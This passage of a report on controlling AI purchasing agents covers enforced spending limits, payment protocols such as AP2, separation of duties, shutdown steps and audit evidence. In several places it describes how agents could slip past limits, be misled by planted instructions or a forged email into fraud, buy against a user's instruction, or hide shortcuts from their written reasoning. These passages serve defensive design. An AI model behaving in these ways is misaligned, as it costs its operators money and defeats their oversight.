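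Consultancies leave more to the agent. Bain & Company's *The Rise of Autonomous Intelligent Procurement* assigns routine purchasing to agents and keeps strategic trade-offs, complex negotiations and ethical judgements with people. It includes supplier onboarding among the tasks that agents can increasingly handle. A person should still make the final check after an agent collects a new supplier's documents, because setting up a fake supplier is a well-known way to steal from a company. Oliver Wyman's *How agentic AI can transform procurement* divides purchasing into "lanes" and expands autonomy one lane at a time, much as the bank would. It measures progress partly by whether exceptions decline, but they could decline either because the agent has improved or because somebody has loosened the rules, and only a random sample would show which.

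*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports "graduated autonomy", in which organisations relax approval as agents demonstrate reliability. For software agents, Taneja and Weber propose requiring 29, 59 or 149 consecutive clean approvals, depending on the type of action, before an agent can act without approval. The most severe actions would always need a person. Even 149 clean approvals are only enough evidence for an error rate under 2%, which in the bank's example justifies a limit of $1,000.

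Their scheme also resets the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. With this rule, an agent with a 1% error rate would need about 1,900 approvals on average to reach the bank's target of 299 clean purchases, while one with a 0.1% error rate would need about 350. The reset suits an agent that is still earning autonomy, but once the agent has it, the three-error rule is more suitable.

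Companies are split between these approaches. In a 2026 survey of 951 respondents, Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* found that 38% described human approval as required, 32% used guardrails with exceptions, and 7% ran fully autonomous agents. The survey covers agents of all kinds, not just those that spend money.

Under such a scheme, people are likely to remain involved in more purchases than the share of automated steps suggests. Pal and Bhattacharya applied a rule to the steps in their purchasing log, sending a step to a person if its value was high, similar cases were rare or the next step was hard to predict. At one setting, 72.2% of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could do so from start to finish. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. A purchase in the log had about six recorded events on average,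 and it was interrupted if any one of them needed a person.

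## Enforcing the limits in purchasing and payment systems

Suppose the laboratory company lets its agent place orders of up to £500 without approval. The company can enforce the limit by setting its purchasing system to reject any larger order from the agent's login. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is quicker, and a capable agent will nearly always comply, but it might overlook a delivery charge, misread a price in dollars or accept a seller's argument that this order is an exception. If the purchasing system also enforces the limit, it will reject an order that exceeds £500 because of such a mistake, and the company won't owe the money. OpenAI's Operator had no such barrier when it bought the $31.43 eggs.

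A limit works only if the agent can't change it or get around it. An agent that can edit the purchasing system's settings can raise its own limit. An agent with a web browser and a saved company card can order from a supplier's website, where the purchasing system's limit doesn't apply. The company therefore has to list every way the agent could commit money, including supplier accounts that accept orders by email, and either block each one or enforce the same limit on it.

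Instructions are still useful because an agent that knows its limit wastes less time on orders that will fail, and because they can cover things that software can't easily check, such as honesty towards suppliers. But enforced limits are a stronger reason to allow autonomy. If no order can exceed £500 and each day's total is capped, the company can let the agent choose freely within those limits.

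### One order through Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, and so treats every agent as a potential attacker. These precautions also stop unintended errors, so they are useful even though the assumption looks pessimistic given how well some newer models resist planted instructions. Ordinary software, not a language model, has to carry out every check.

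The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate, checkout and payment. Each can be *open*, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, covering one specific purchase. Older guides, such as one from PayPal, describe intent, cart and payment mandates instead.

| Older name | Closest current version | What it contains | Who signs | Who checks |
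|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Open checkout and payment mandates | Allowed items, quantity, sellers, amount and dates | The buyer | The seller checks the items; the card provider checks the payment |
| Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | The final basket, which the seller has also signed | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The seller |
| Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | Payee, amount and card | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The card provider, card network and payment processor |

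Suppose the agent wants to buy 40 boxes of pipette tips for £600. This is above the agent's limit, so the laboratory manager has to approve the order. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of it. The agent then drafts both closed mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no AI model controls. The manager sees the items, price, supplier and card, and signs by confirming the order, for example with a fingerprint.

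Next, the agent sends the payment mandate to the card provider, which checks it and issues a token for that payment. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the mandate with its own basket and asks its payment processor to charge the card. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt. Both mandates contain a *hash* of the supplier's record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. If the agent changed 40 boxes to 400 after the manager signed, the codes would no longer match and the supplier would have to refuse the order.

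Now suppose the laboratory needs only 30 boxes, at a total of £450, and the manager will be away when the agent buys them. Before leaving, the manager signs open mandates that allow one supplier, either of two suitable brands, exactly 30 boxes and a maximum of £480. The mandates also identify the agent's signing key, so that no other software can use them, and include an expiry time. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last an hour.

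When the agent finds the tips, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the manager's open ones. The supplier checks the items and quantity, and the card provider checks the payee and amount. If either finds a condition it doesn't recognise, the check fails. A supplier that is unsure what the manager wants can send the order back for the manager to confirm.

The check on the amount is stronger than the check on the items, because the supplier checks the items and profits from the sale. The card provider, which checks the amount, has less reason to approve a bad order but doesn't see the items. If a careless or dishonest supplier accepted an order for 20 boxes at £24 instead of 30 at £15, the card provider would approve the £480 payment. The signed mandates would at least help the company prove what had happened.

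Protection against duplicate orders also depends partly on the buyer. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt failed. The card provider may reject duplicates but is not required to, so the company should keep the agent's signing key in separate software that refuses to sign twice. The AP2 documentation suggests something similar.

A more mundane risk is that two systems interpret the same limit differently. The documentation defines the maximum amount in pence or cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a company entered a £480 limit as 48,000 pence and the card provider's software read the figure as pounds, the limit would become £48,000. Testing a £481 order before going live would reveal the error.

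The protocol doesn't yet suit most business purchasing. It began with cards, and support for bank transfers is planned. It also authorises payment at checkout, while the laboratory company normally pays after a three-way match. If the company pays for 40 boxes by card and 36 arrive, it has to ask for £60 back instead of withholding it.

AP2 is also still changing. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that v0.2 is a pre-release version. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, now oversees AP2 and says work on the standards has begun. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says this oversight will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. It is hard to find a company that buys its supplies using AP2.

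### Cards, checkout tokens and stablecoins

For now, a single-use virtual card is probably the easiest way to enforce a limit on payments. The card issuer creates a card number for one purchase and can restrict it to, for example, £600, one supplier and three days. The issuer declines any payment outside those limits, whatever the agent requests. Companies have long used virtual cards for travel and supplier payments. However, the issuer usually sees only the supplier and the total, so it would also approve a £600 order for the wrong items.

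Visa's and Mastercard's schemes give an agent a token in place of a card number. According to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, the schemes confirm the agent's identity and the user's authorisation at checkout. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which is compatible with AP2, creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says this log matters because an agent may act hours or days after receiving its instructions, when the buyer's intention is less clear than when a person taps a card.

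Limits that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase might exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Shops, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what the buyer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In September 2026 EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, published a draft for a shared service where all three could register and look up this information. Until such a service is available, a company has to keep its own running total.

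OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) lists the protocol's steps as creating, retrieving, updating, and completing or cancelling a checkout session. Stripe's payment token can limit the charge to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period. The protocol started in 2025 with consumer purchases inside ChatGPT.

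In x402, a protocol developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment for that amount. This suits purchases of a few pence, such as a single database search, for which card fees would be too high. The protocol doesn't set a budget, so the agent's wallet has to enforce one. An AP2 extension, described in PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, lets agents pay through x402 from crypto wallets. The extension could add signed limits but wouldn't make the payments reversible.

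| Method | Limits enforced outside the agent | Getting the money back | Use by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Items, quantity, seller, amount and dates | Depends on the payment method | Very early |
| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | Card controls tied to the agent's token | Refund or card dispute | Early; mostly aimed at consumers |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Seller, amount and expiry | Refund or card dispute | Mostly consumer purchases |
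| Single-use virtual card | Amount, supplier and expiry | Refund or card dispute | Widespread |
| Stablecoins through x402 | The amount of each payment; the wallet has to add a budget | Only if the seller agrees | Mostly small payments for data and software |

In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, are working to make their protocols compatible. A company that keeps its main limits in its own purchasing system can change payment methods without rewriting those limits, and can use each protocol's checks as a second barrier.

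### What a valid signature leaves open

Troy Mann of the banking technology company FIS says the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it (PYMNTS, *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction*, 2026). Signed mandates are fairly good evidence of who gave permission, but they don't show that anyone needed the purchase. If the agent used AP2 to order chemicals for the retired blood analyser, every signature would be valid and an honest supplier would fill the order correctly.

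A signature also doesn't show that the manager had authority to spend the money. AP2's standard mandates have no field for a manager's delegated authority, so a manager whose limit is £5,000 could sign a technically valid mandate for £8,000. The purchasing system has to check the manager's limit before the manager signs.

Another weakness is that the agent drafts the mandate that limits it. Khan and colleagues cite a security test of AP2 in which planted instructions could distort the agent's reasoning, and therefore the mandate, before anyone signed it. The signatures would then protect the wrong order. A busy manager may not notice that the draft allows 300 boxes instead of 30. It is safer for the purchasing system to fill in the quantity from the stock request and the price from the contract, and to show the manager anything the agent changed.

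Several companies' records may all be accurate without showing whether a buyer wanted a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a general permission the person gave weeks earlier, without seeing that day's instruction.

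A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify a user's permission. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the original instruction to the final charge. A company can create much of that chain by numbering each stock request and putting that number on the order, mandate, delivery record and invoice.

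De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan would go further and release money only once there is enough evidence that the agent met its obligation. Their system would help with a $40,000 part that might not meet the specification. For pipette tips, it is cheaper to have a technician check the delivery, but that check would reveal the problem with the chemicals only if the technician knew the analyser was gone.

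### Splitting permissions between agents

If a single agent has access to every purchasing and payment system, deceiving that agent can be enough to complete a fraud. For example, a forged email might persuade it that a supplier has a new bank account. The agent then changes the supplier's record, creates an order to match a forged invoice for £13,000, marks the goods as received, pays the invoice and posts the cost to laboratory consumables. The supplier record, order and receipt all match the invoice because the same agent entered them.

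A separate approval step doesn't help if the agent can undo it elsewhere. The trade site NHIMG warns that a control only moves the risk if the same identity can also alter supplier details, suppress alerts or rerun a failed payment without review. Agents that share a login count as one identity even if they have different names, and NHIMG also finds that segregation of duties tends to break down when automated workflows reuse one technical identity at several stages of approval.

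Giving each agent a separate identity isn't enough if nobody reviews the whole chain of transactions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents each worked in a different system. One closed sales, another recorded revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfil the contracts and a fourth updated commissions. Every agent had proper permission, but no person reviewed the economics of the whole deal. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the profit left after the outside costs. The problem is plausible, but the case may be only an illustration, since Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company and work for PwC, which sells advice on such problems.

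Something similar could happen when the laboratory company buys a software subscription. One agent adds the seller to the approved list, a second orders a £450 licence and a third accepts the seller's confirmation email as proof of delivery. No agent has broken its rules, but together they have paid a new supplier that no person at the company knows about. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking segregation of duties across the full chain and using shared identifiers to trace each transaction. The company could also block the first payment to any supplier that a person hasn't verified.

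This split would work for the pipette tips:

| Who or what | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent | Copy prices and delivery dates from suppliers' emails into fixed fields | Place orders or change supplier records |
| Ordering agent | Read stock counts, contracts and quotes, and submit orders | Add suppliers, record deliveries or reach the bank |
| Technician | Count goods and record deliveries | Change orders or invoices |
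| Matching agent | Compare the three documents and report mismatches | Edit the documents or release money |
| Payment software with no AI model | Pay matched invoices of up to £500 to the account on file | Change that account |
| Supplier records clerk | Add suppliers, and change bank details after a phone call | Place orders or release payments |
| Accounts payable clerk | Release payments above £500 | Change supplier records |
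| Bookkeeping agent | Post new entries | Alter or delete old ones |

With these permissions, the forged email fails at several points. The email agent can pass on the new account number, but only the clerk can change the record, after phoning the supplier. The invoice matches no order or delivery, and a person must release a payment of £13,000. Oracle's *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations* describes a similar pause in the company's own product, where the payments agent prepares a transaction and completes it only after a person approves.

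The split means the company has to maintain four agents and several sets of permissions, even for a purchase as small as a box of plastic tips. A small firm might reasonably combine the email and matching agents, since neither can commit money, but it shouldn't combine the ordering agent with the payment software. An administrator who can edit every agent could undo the separation, so a second person should approve changes to permissions.

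### Writing a limit as a policy rule

A *policy rule* states a limit in a form that software can apply to every order in the same way. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard format that names who is acting, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and under what conditions. The result is to allow the action, deny it or send it to a person. A simplified rule for the ordering agent might look like this:

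```
id:        AR-LAB-01
subject:   ordering-agent
action:    place_order
resource:  laboratory_consumables
condition: supplier is on the approved list
           AND unit price <= contract price
           AND this laboratory's orders to this supplier
               over 7 days, including this one, <= £500
effect:    allow
```

The order for 30 boxes at £15 passes if the laboratory has bought nothing else from that supplier in the past week. Another 30 boxes three days later would bring the total to £900, which the rule doesn't allow. A second rule should send any consumables order that fails these conditions to the manager, and the system should refuse everything that no rule covers.

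The software that applies the rule has to get the contract price and past orders from the company's records, not from the agent. It also has to reserve the money before it approves an order. Otherwise, if the agent submits two £300 orders at the same moment, the software may find no spending recorded for the week both times and approve both. If the software can't reach the records, it should hold the order.

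Mavračić describes a policy card as sitting with the agent and guiding what it does. If the agent merely reads the card, the card is only a better-organised instruction. The format also allows for enforcement, in which a separate system checks the agent's requests against the card before they reach the purchasing system.

The format also keeps a version history, and each exception must include its approver, a reason and an expiry date. If a laboratory needs £2,000 of supplies during an outbreak, for example, the manager can get a three-day exception, and nobody has to remember to restore the old limit.

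### Stopping an agent

Switching off the agent may not stop its spending. Suppliers may already have its orders, the bank may have its payments, and other agents may be working on tasks it gave them. A permission can also outlast the login that created it. In AP2, a signed open mandate generally remains valid until it expires, and the specification largely leaves cancelling mandates to the agent's application. If 60 mandates of up to £480 each are open, the agent could still commit up to £28,800. The company should count open mandates towards the agent's daily cap and keep their expiry times short.

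The order of the steps matters because some money leaves within seconds:

1. **Block new orders and payments in the company's own systems.** One switch should make every rule for the agent return "deny" and pause the next payment run. This works even while outside permissions are still valid.
2. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** These include its login, access tokens, signing key and virtual cards, and those of any agents it started. The company should also ask its card provider to refuse the open mandates and cancel unused payment tokens.
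3. **Hold unsettled payments.** Someone in accounts payable should phone the bank, starting with the payments due to leave first. Freezing a card stops new charges but may not stop one that the bank has already authorised.
4. **Cancel open orders.** A buyer should contact suppliers, starting with goods that are about to ship and can't come back. The buyer should leave in place any orders that the laboratories really need.
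5. **Save the evidence.** Staff should copy the agent's logs, instructions, model version and limits before anyone resets it. They should suspend its account, not delete it.
6. **Restart with new credentials and a lower limit.** The person who owns the agent should first explain what went wrong, and someone else should agree to the restart.

Steps 3 and 4 can happen at the same time if different people do them. The agent shouldn't cancel its own orders, since whatever caused the bad orders may also affect the cancellations.

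The payment method determines how much the third step can achieve. In the UK, a Faster Payment usually arrives almost immediately, and the company can't simply take it back. A stablecoin transfer also leaves almost no time to notice a mistake. A Bacs payment takes three working days, and the bank may be able to withdraw it early in that period. For a supplier with 30-day terms, this slower method has no disadvantage for the company and gives it time to notice a mistake.

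Anyone in accounts payable should be able to start the shutdown without asking permission, since a false alarm only delays a few orders. The company should also rehearse the shutdown with harmless test orders and measure how long the agent can keep spending after the alarm. If that takes 40 minutes to stop, and the agent's caps let it commit £3,000 in that time, the company should expect to lose up to £3,000 in a real shutdown.

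## Giving auditors evidence that the controls worked

Suppose the laboratory company's limits hold all year. No order above £500 goes out without a manager's approval, and nobody has to shut the agent down. The auditor still needs evidence that the limits held, and can't rely on the company's word or on the fact that no money went missing. The company can't create most of that evidence afterwards, so it has to decide what to record before the agent places its first order.

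### What management and the auditor have to do

The most demanding general rules are in Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. They apply to the laboratory company if its shares also trade in New York. Management must assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

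The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the US. The standard covers controls meant to ensure that a company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". A missing approval can therefore count against the company even if it needed the goods and paid a fair price.

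The audit doesn't test whether a purchase was sensible, so a clean opinion is weak evidence that an agent makes good purchases. If the agent orders 400 boxes of pipette tips instead of 40, and the company records 400 boxes at the right price, the accounts may still be accurate.

The auditor starts with the accounts and works out where a large error could arise. Next, the auditor usually does a *walkthrough*, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts with the same documents and software the staff use. The auditor then tests the controls that matter most. Asking staff how a control works gives the weakest evidence and is never enough by itself. Watching them gives stronger evidence, inspecting documents is stronger still, and performing the control again is strongest.

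Under a second standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and electronic records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. A new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passes to its auditor, and applies to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor has to understand where the information came from, and test either whether the company changed it or how well the company controls it. If an agent copies prices from suppliers' emails into a database, the company should keep the emails so that the auditor can check the prices against them.

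The UK asks for less. Under the Corporate Governance Code, a listed company's board should declare whether its material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. This applies to financial years starting from January 2026. A board can depart from the Code if it explains why, and the auditor doesn't have to give a separate opinion on the controls.

### What regulators have said about AI

There still appears to be no audit standard written for companies whose controls involve AI agents. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, an accounting official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), named risk assessments and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A year later her colleague Michal Dusza said the technology was changing too fast for the SEC to write anything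 "prescriptive or definitive", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting*. The article points companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance in the meantime.

Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB board member Christina Ho thought the agency had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear guidance based on principles. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* reports that the PCAOB has since asked for views on how to update its standards for AI, and that its latest amendments on electronic evidence do not specifically cover AI. In June, the PCAOB announced a process for audit firms to consult its staff about applying the standards, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). CalCPA expects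 firms to use the process for new questions about AI.

Much of the other official comment concerns auditors' own tools. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on them in June 2025, and the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, has gone a little further. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes its October practice aid, which tells auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. The AICPA plans to add more detail on judging evidence when a client uses AI, which is the guidance the laboratory company needs most. Until then, two auditors could reasonably ask for different evidence, so the company should agree a list with its auditor before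 the agent starts buying.

### Testing the limits, the agent and the approver

Auditors know how to test software and how to test people, but an agent doesn't fit either method well.

A fixed program that rejects a £501 order today will reject one tomorrow unless somebody changes it. The PCAOB therefore allows *benchmarking*, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and in later years only has to confirm that it hasn't changed. The company must also have effective controls over changes to its programs, access to them and how they run, and the auditor has to keep testing those controls.

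People may not apply a control the same way every time, so auditors sample their decisions from different parts of the year. For a control that a person performs many times a day, auditors commonly test 25 to 60 items.

An agent may answer differently when given the same invoice twice, and its vendor may update the model without the company changing any settings. Benchmarking suits a control that matches a defined piece of software, rarely changes, and leaves a reliable record of when each version went live. A language model doesn't meet the first condition and may not meet the other two.

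Sampling also works less well for an AI agent than for a clerk, because the vendor may update the model during the year. If an auditor tests 60 items and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. But if the vendor updated the model twice, and the auditor tested 20 items from each of the three versions, the limit for each version rises to about 14%.

The company can make the problem smaller by testing each part of the system separately.

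| Part | What can change | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit in the purchasing system | Somebody edits the rule, or the data it uses | Try orders on both sides of the limit once, then check the record of changes |
| Agent | Its answers vary, and the model or instructions change | Redo a random sample from the original documents, and run standard cases every week and after every change |
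| Human approver | Attention and staff | Sample the approvals for authority and timing, and plant errors |

To test the limit, the auditor might submit orders for £500 and £501, then two for £300 within a week. The auditor also has to check who can change the approved supplier list and the contract prices, since the rule depends on them. The PCAOB warns that an automated control may stop working if it assumes only positive amounts and somebody starts entering credits. The laboratory company's weekly limit could fail this way if staff record a £450 refund as a negative order, because the running total falls by £450 and the agent can spend the money again.

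A person or an ordinary program should redo a sample of the agent's work. Running the agent again shows how consistent its results are, but not whether they are right. Suppose it is given an invoice for 40 boxes and a delivery record for 36, and it reports the mismatch in 18 of 20 runs. A single test would have had a 90% chance of missing the fault, because the agent would have reported the mismatch correctly.

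Records can prove that someone with enough authority clicked to approve the order before it went out. Under the standard, auditors also consider whether that person was competent to perform the control. The share of planted errors that managers catch is much better evidence of competence than their job titles.

The people who built the agent shouldn't run these tests. Auditors may use work by a company's own staff, but not if the testers have little objectivity, however competent they are.

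The auditor's opinion on controls applies to one date, usually the last day of the financial year, so the timing of a model change matters too. If the vendor changes the model on 1 December and the year ends on 31 December, the auditor has one month of evidence about the new version. At 20,000 orders a year, that is still well over a thousand orders to sample. But a control that staff perform monthly, such as comparing supplier statements with the ledger, will have operated only once. Keeping the same model from early autumn until the year ends is simpler.

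### What COSO expects

The most detailed guidance so far is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026). It isn't binding, but auditors have to judge a company's controls against the same framework that management uses, which is commonly COSO's.

COSO sorts uses of AI into eight types by what the system does. A single purchase can involve all of them.

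| COSO's type | In the purchase of pipette tips |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the price and quantity on an invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting "4 cartons of 10" into 40 boxes |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching the order, delivery and invoice |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running the steps from stock count to order |
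| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting how many tips the laboratory will use |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging an unusual order |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarising the purchasing policy |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answering the manager's questions about a quote |

The list shows where an error starts and how far it can spread. If the agent reads "4 cartons" as four boxes, every later step will use the wrong number. COSO's general principle is that controls should treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation", since an output can sound certain and still be wrong. For example, "the three documents match" is a claim until something other than the agent has compared them.

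Two of the types matter most for spending.

| | Transaction processing and reconciliation | Autonomous task execution |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Misclassified transactions; thresholds that gradually loosen; one person who both sets up and reviews the system | Work that takes a route which breaks segregation of duties; unapproved changes to the route |
| Controls | Automatic posting only above a tested confidence level; exceptions go to a person; several people approve changes to settings; staff periodically redo the work | Simulation of changes before they go live; several people approve them; the system shows why it chose a route |
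| Metrics | Share of automatic postings within tolerance; age of exceptions; rates of reversal and override | Share of automatic approvals within the rules; rates of override and escalation; conflicts of duties |

COSO describes these as minimum expectations but sets no thresholds, so a company still has to decide what counts as "within tolerance". Some of the metrics are also ambiguous, and a low override rate is as easy to misread as a low rejection rate. The controls for autonomous task execution are limited for an agent that can spend money. COSO's example is a system that mistakenly sent audit files to a junior employee, and the listed controls include no spending limits, so the laboratory company would have to add its own.

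COSO defines *AI reliance* as using an AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. A company that relies on AI in this way must document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

Under this definition, a clerk who approves payments because the matching agent shows a green tick is relying on AI. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's answer doesn't reduce the evidence the company needs. If the clerk redoes the match for all or a sample of the invoices, COSO no longer counts the approval as reliance on AI. This seems generous for a sample, because only the agent has matched the remaining invoices.

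The company could avoid much of the burden by using ordinary software for the comparison. Checking whether 40 equals 36 doesn't require a language model, and COSO advises companies to consider whether simpler automation would be more reliable. The agent might still read the invoice and write to the supplier about the missing boxes. The auditor could then benchmark the comparison and concentrate on whether the agent read the invoice correctly.

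COSO also suggests that control failure may have to be defined by acceptable error levels instead of pass or fail. The PCAOB already accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. But a company shouldn't apply one tolerance to every kind of error. It might accept putting 1% of orders in the wrong expense category, but not sending 1% of payments to the wrong account.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* uses COSO's guidance to argue for moving from testing controls on a single date towards continuously monitoring figures such as transaction size and override rates. Deloitte sells audits and advice, so it would benefit from the extra work, but a model that can change in any month needs more than an annual test.

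### Reconstructing one purchase

Suppose the auditor selects a £540 payment for pipette tips. The auditor should select it from the bank statement, because a sample from the agent's log can't include purchases missing from that log. The agent had ordered 40 boxes at £15 each. The £600 total was above its limit, so the order needed the laboratory manager's approval, which the manager gave. Only 36 boxes arrived, and the company paid only for those.

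| Record | What it proves | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in force that day | The manager could approve £600, and the agent couldn't | Nobody can show that the purchase was authorised |
| Model and instruction version | Which agent acted | The company's test results may belong to a different version |
| Data the agent saw | The stock count and contract price behind the order | A bad decision looks the same as bad data |
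| Offers compared | Which suppliers and prices were available | The company can't show why it didn't pay less |
| Limit checks | The purchasing system stopped the order at £500 | The agent may simply have chosen to ask |
| Approval | Who agreed, to what and when | The approval control failed for this purchase |
| Order | What the company committed to buy | The invoice has nothing to match |
| Delivery record | 36 boxes arrived | The company may have paid for nothing |
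| Invoice and payment | £540 went to the account on file | Somebody else may have received the money |
| Ledger entry | The cost is in the right account and month | The accounts may omit it or count it twice |

The company can replace some of these records. The supplier can send another copy of the order and the invoice, the carrier may have proof of delivery, and the bank can confirm the payment. These copies may even be better evidence than the company's own, because they come from outsiders. But no outsider can say what the agent's limit was that day, which instructions it had or what stock count it saw. The company can't replace those records, so it should protect them first.

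Evidence of what an agent was authorised to spend is easy to get wrong, because a settings screen usually shows only the current limit. If the company raised the agent's limit from £500 to £1,000 in September, a screenshot taken the following January won't show that a £600 order in March needed approval. The system has to keep every past limit and the dates it applied.

Times recorded by different systems also have to be comparable. If the approval system records the manager's approval at 10:14 and the purchasing system records the order at 10:09, the manager appears to have approved the order five minutes after it went out. The auditor will count this as an exception unless the company can prove that a clock was wrong.

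Good records can also explain a bad purchase. A record of what the agent saw when it bought chemicals for the retired blood analyser would show that the mistake came from a stock system that still listed the analyser. Without that record, the company might spend weeks adjusting an agent that had followed the data it was given.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

An agent can also log its reasons, such as "I chose this supplier because it could deliver by Thursday." But the model may have chosen the supplier for another reason, such as its position at the top of a list, so an auditor can't assume the log shows how the agent decided.

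In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that developers penalising shortcuts in one training run had accidentally applied the penalty to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cleaner reasoning therefore didn't mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

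This was only one training run, and the model wasn't buying anything, so it doesn't show that purchasing agents usually hide their reasons. But the laboratory company can't see how its vendor trained the model, so it can't rule out something similar. The company also shouldn't reward an agent for explanations that auditors like, since the agent might learn to write explanations they like better without making different decisions.

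Reading an agent's reasons is closest to asking an employee for an explanation, which the PCAOB does not accept as sufficient evidence that a control works. An employee can at least be held responsible for a false statement, and other people may remember what happened.

The auditor can still use the agent's stated reason by checking whether the quote promised delivery by Thursday. In a test copy of the system, the company can swap the two suppliers' delivery dates and run the choice 20 times with each set of dates. If the agent keeps choosing the same supplier, the delivery date probably wasn't the reason. This tests how the agent tends to behave, so it can't prove why the agent made one particular choice in March.

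### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

UK law requires a public company to keep its accounting records for six years. An AI vendor may delete its own logs after a month, so the company needs its own copy. The vendor will probably also withdraw the model within a few years, after which nobody can run it again. Storage limits don't justify keeping less, since 20,000 orders a year take up only four gigabytes, even at 200 kilobytes each.

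The agent shouldn't write the only record of what it did. If the purchasing system logs the order, the policy software logs the spending-limit check and the bank logs the payment, the agent would have to deceive or control all three to hide a purchase. The agent's own log can then add details the other systems don't have, such as the offers it compared.

The company can make changes to the log detectable by including a hash of each entry in the next one. If somebody edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry that follows. An administrator with access to the whole log could hide an edit by recalculating every later hash, so the company should send the latest hash each day to someone outside the administrator's control, such as the internal audit team. These measures can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so they wouldn't reveal that an agent had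 recorded a delivery check it never made.

### What a supplier's assurance report covers

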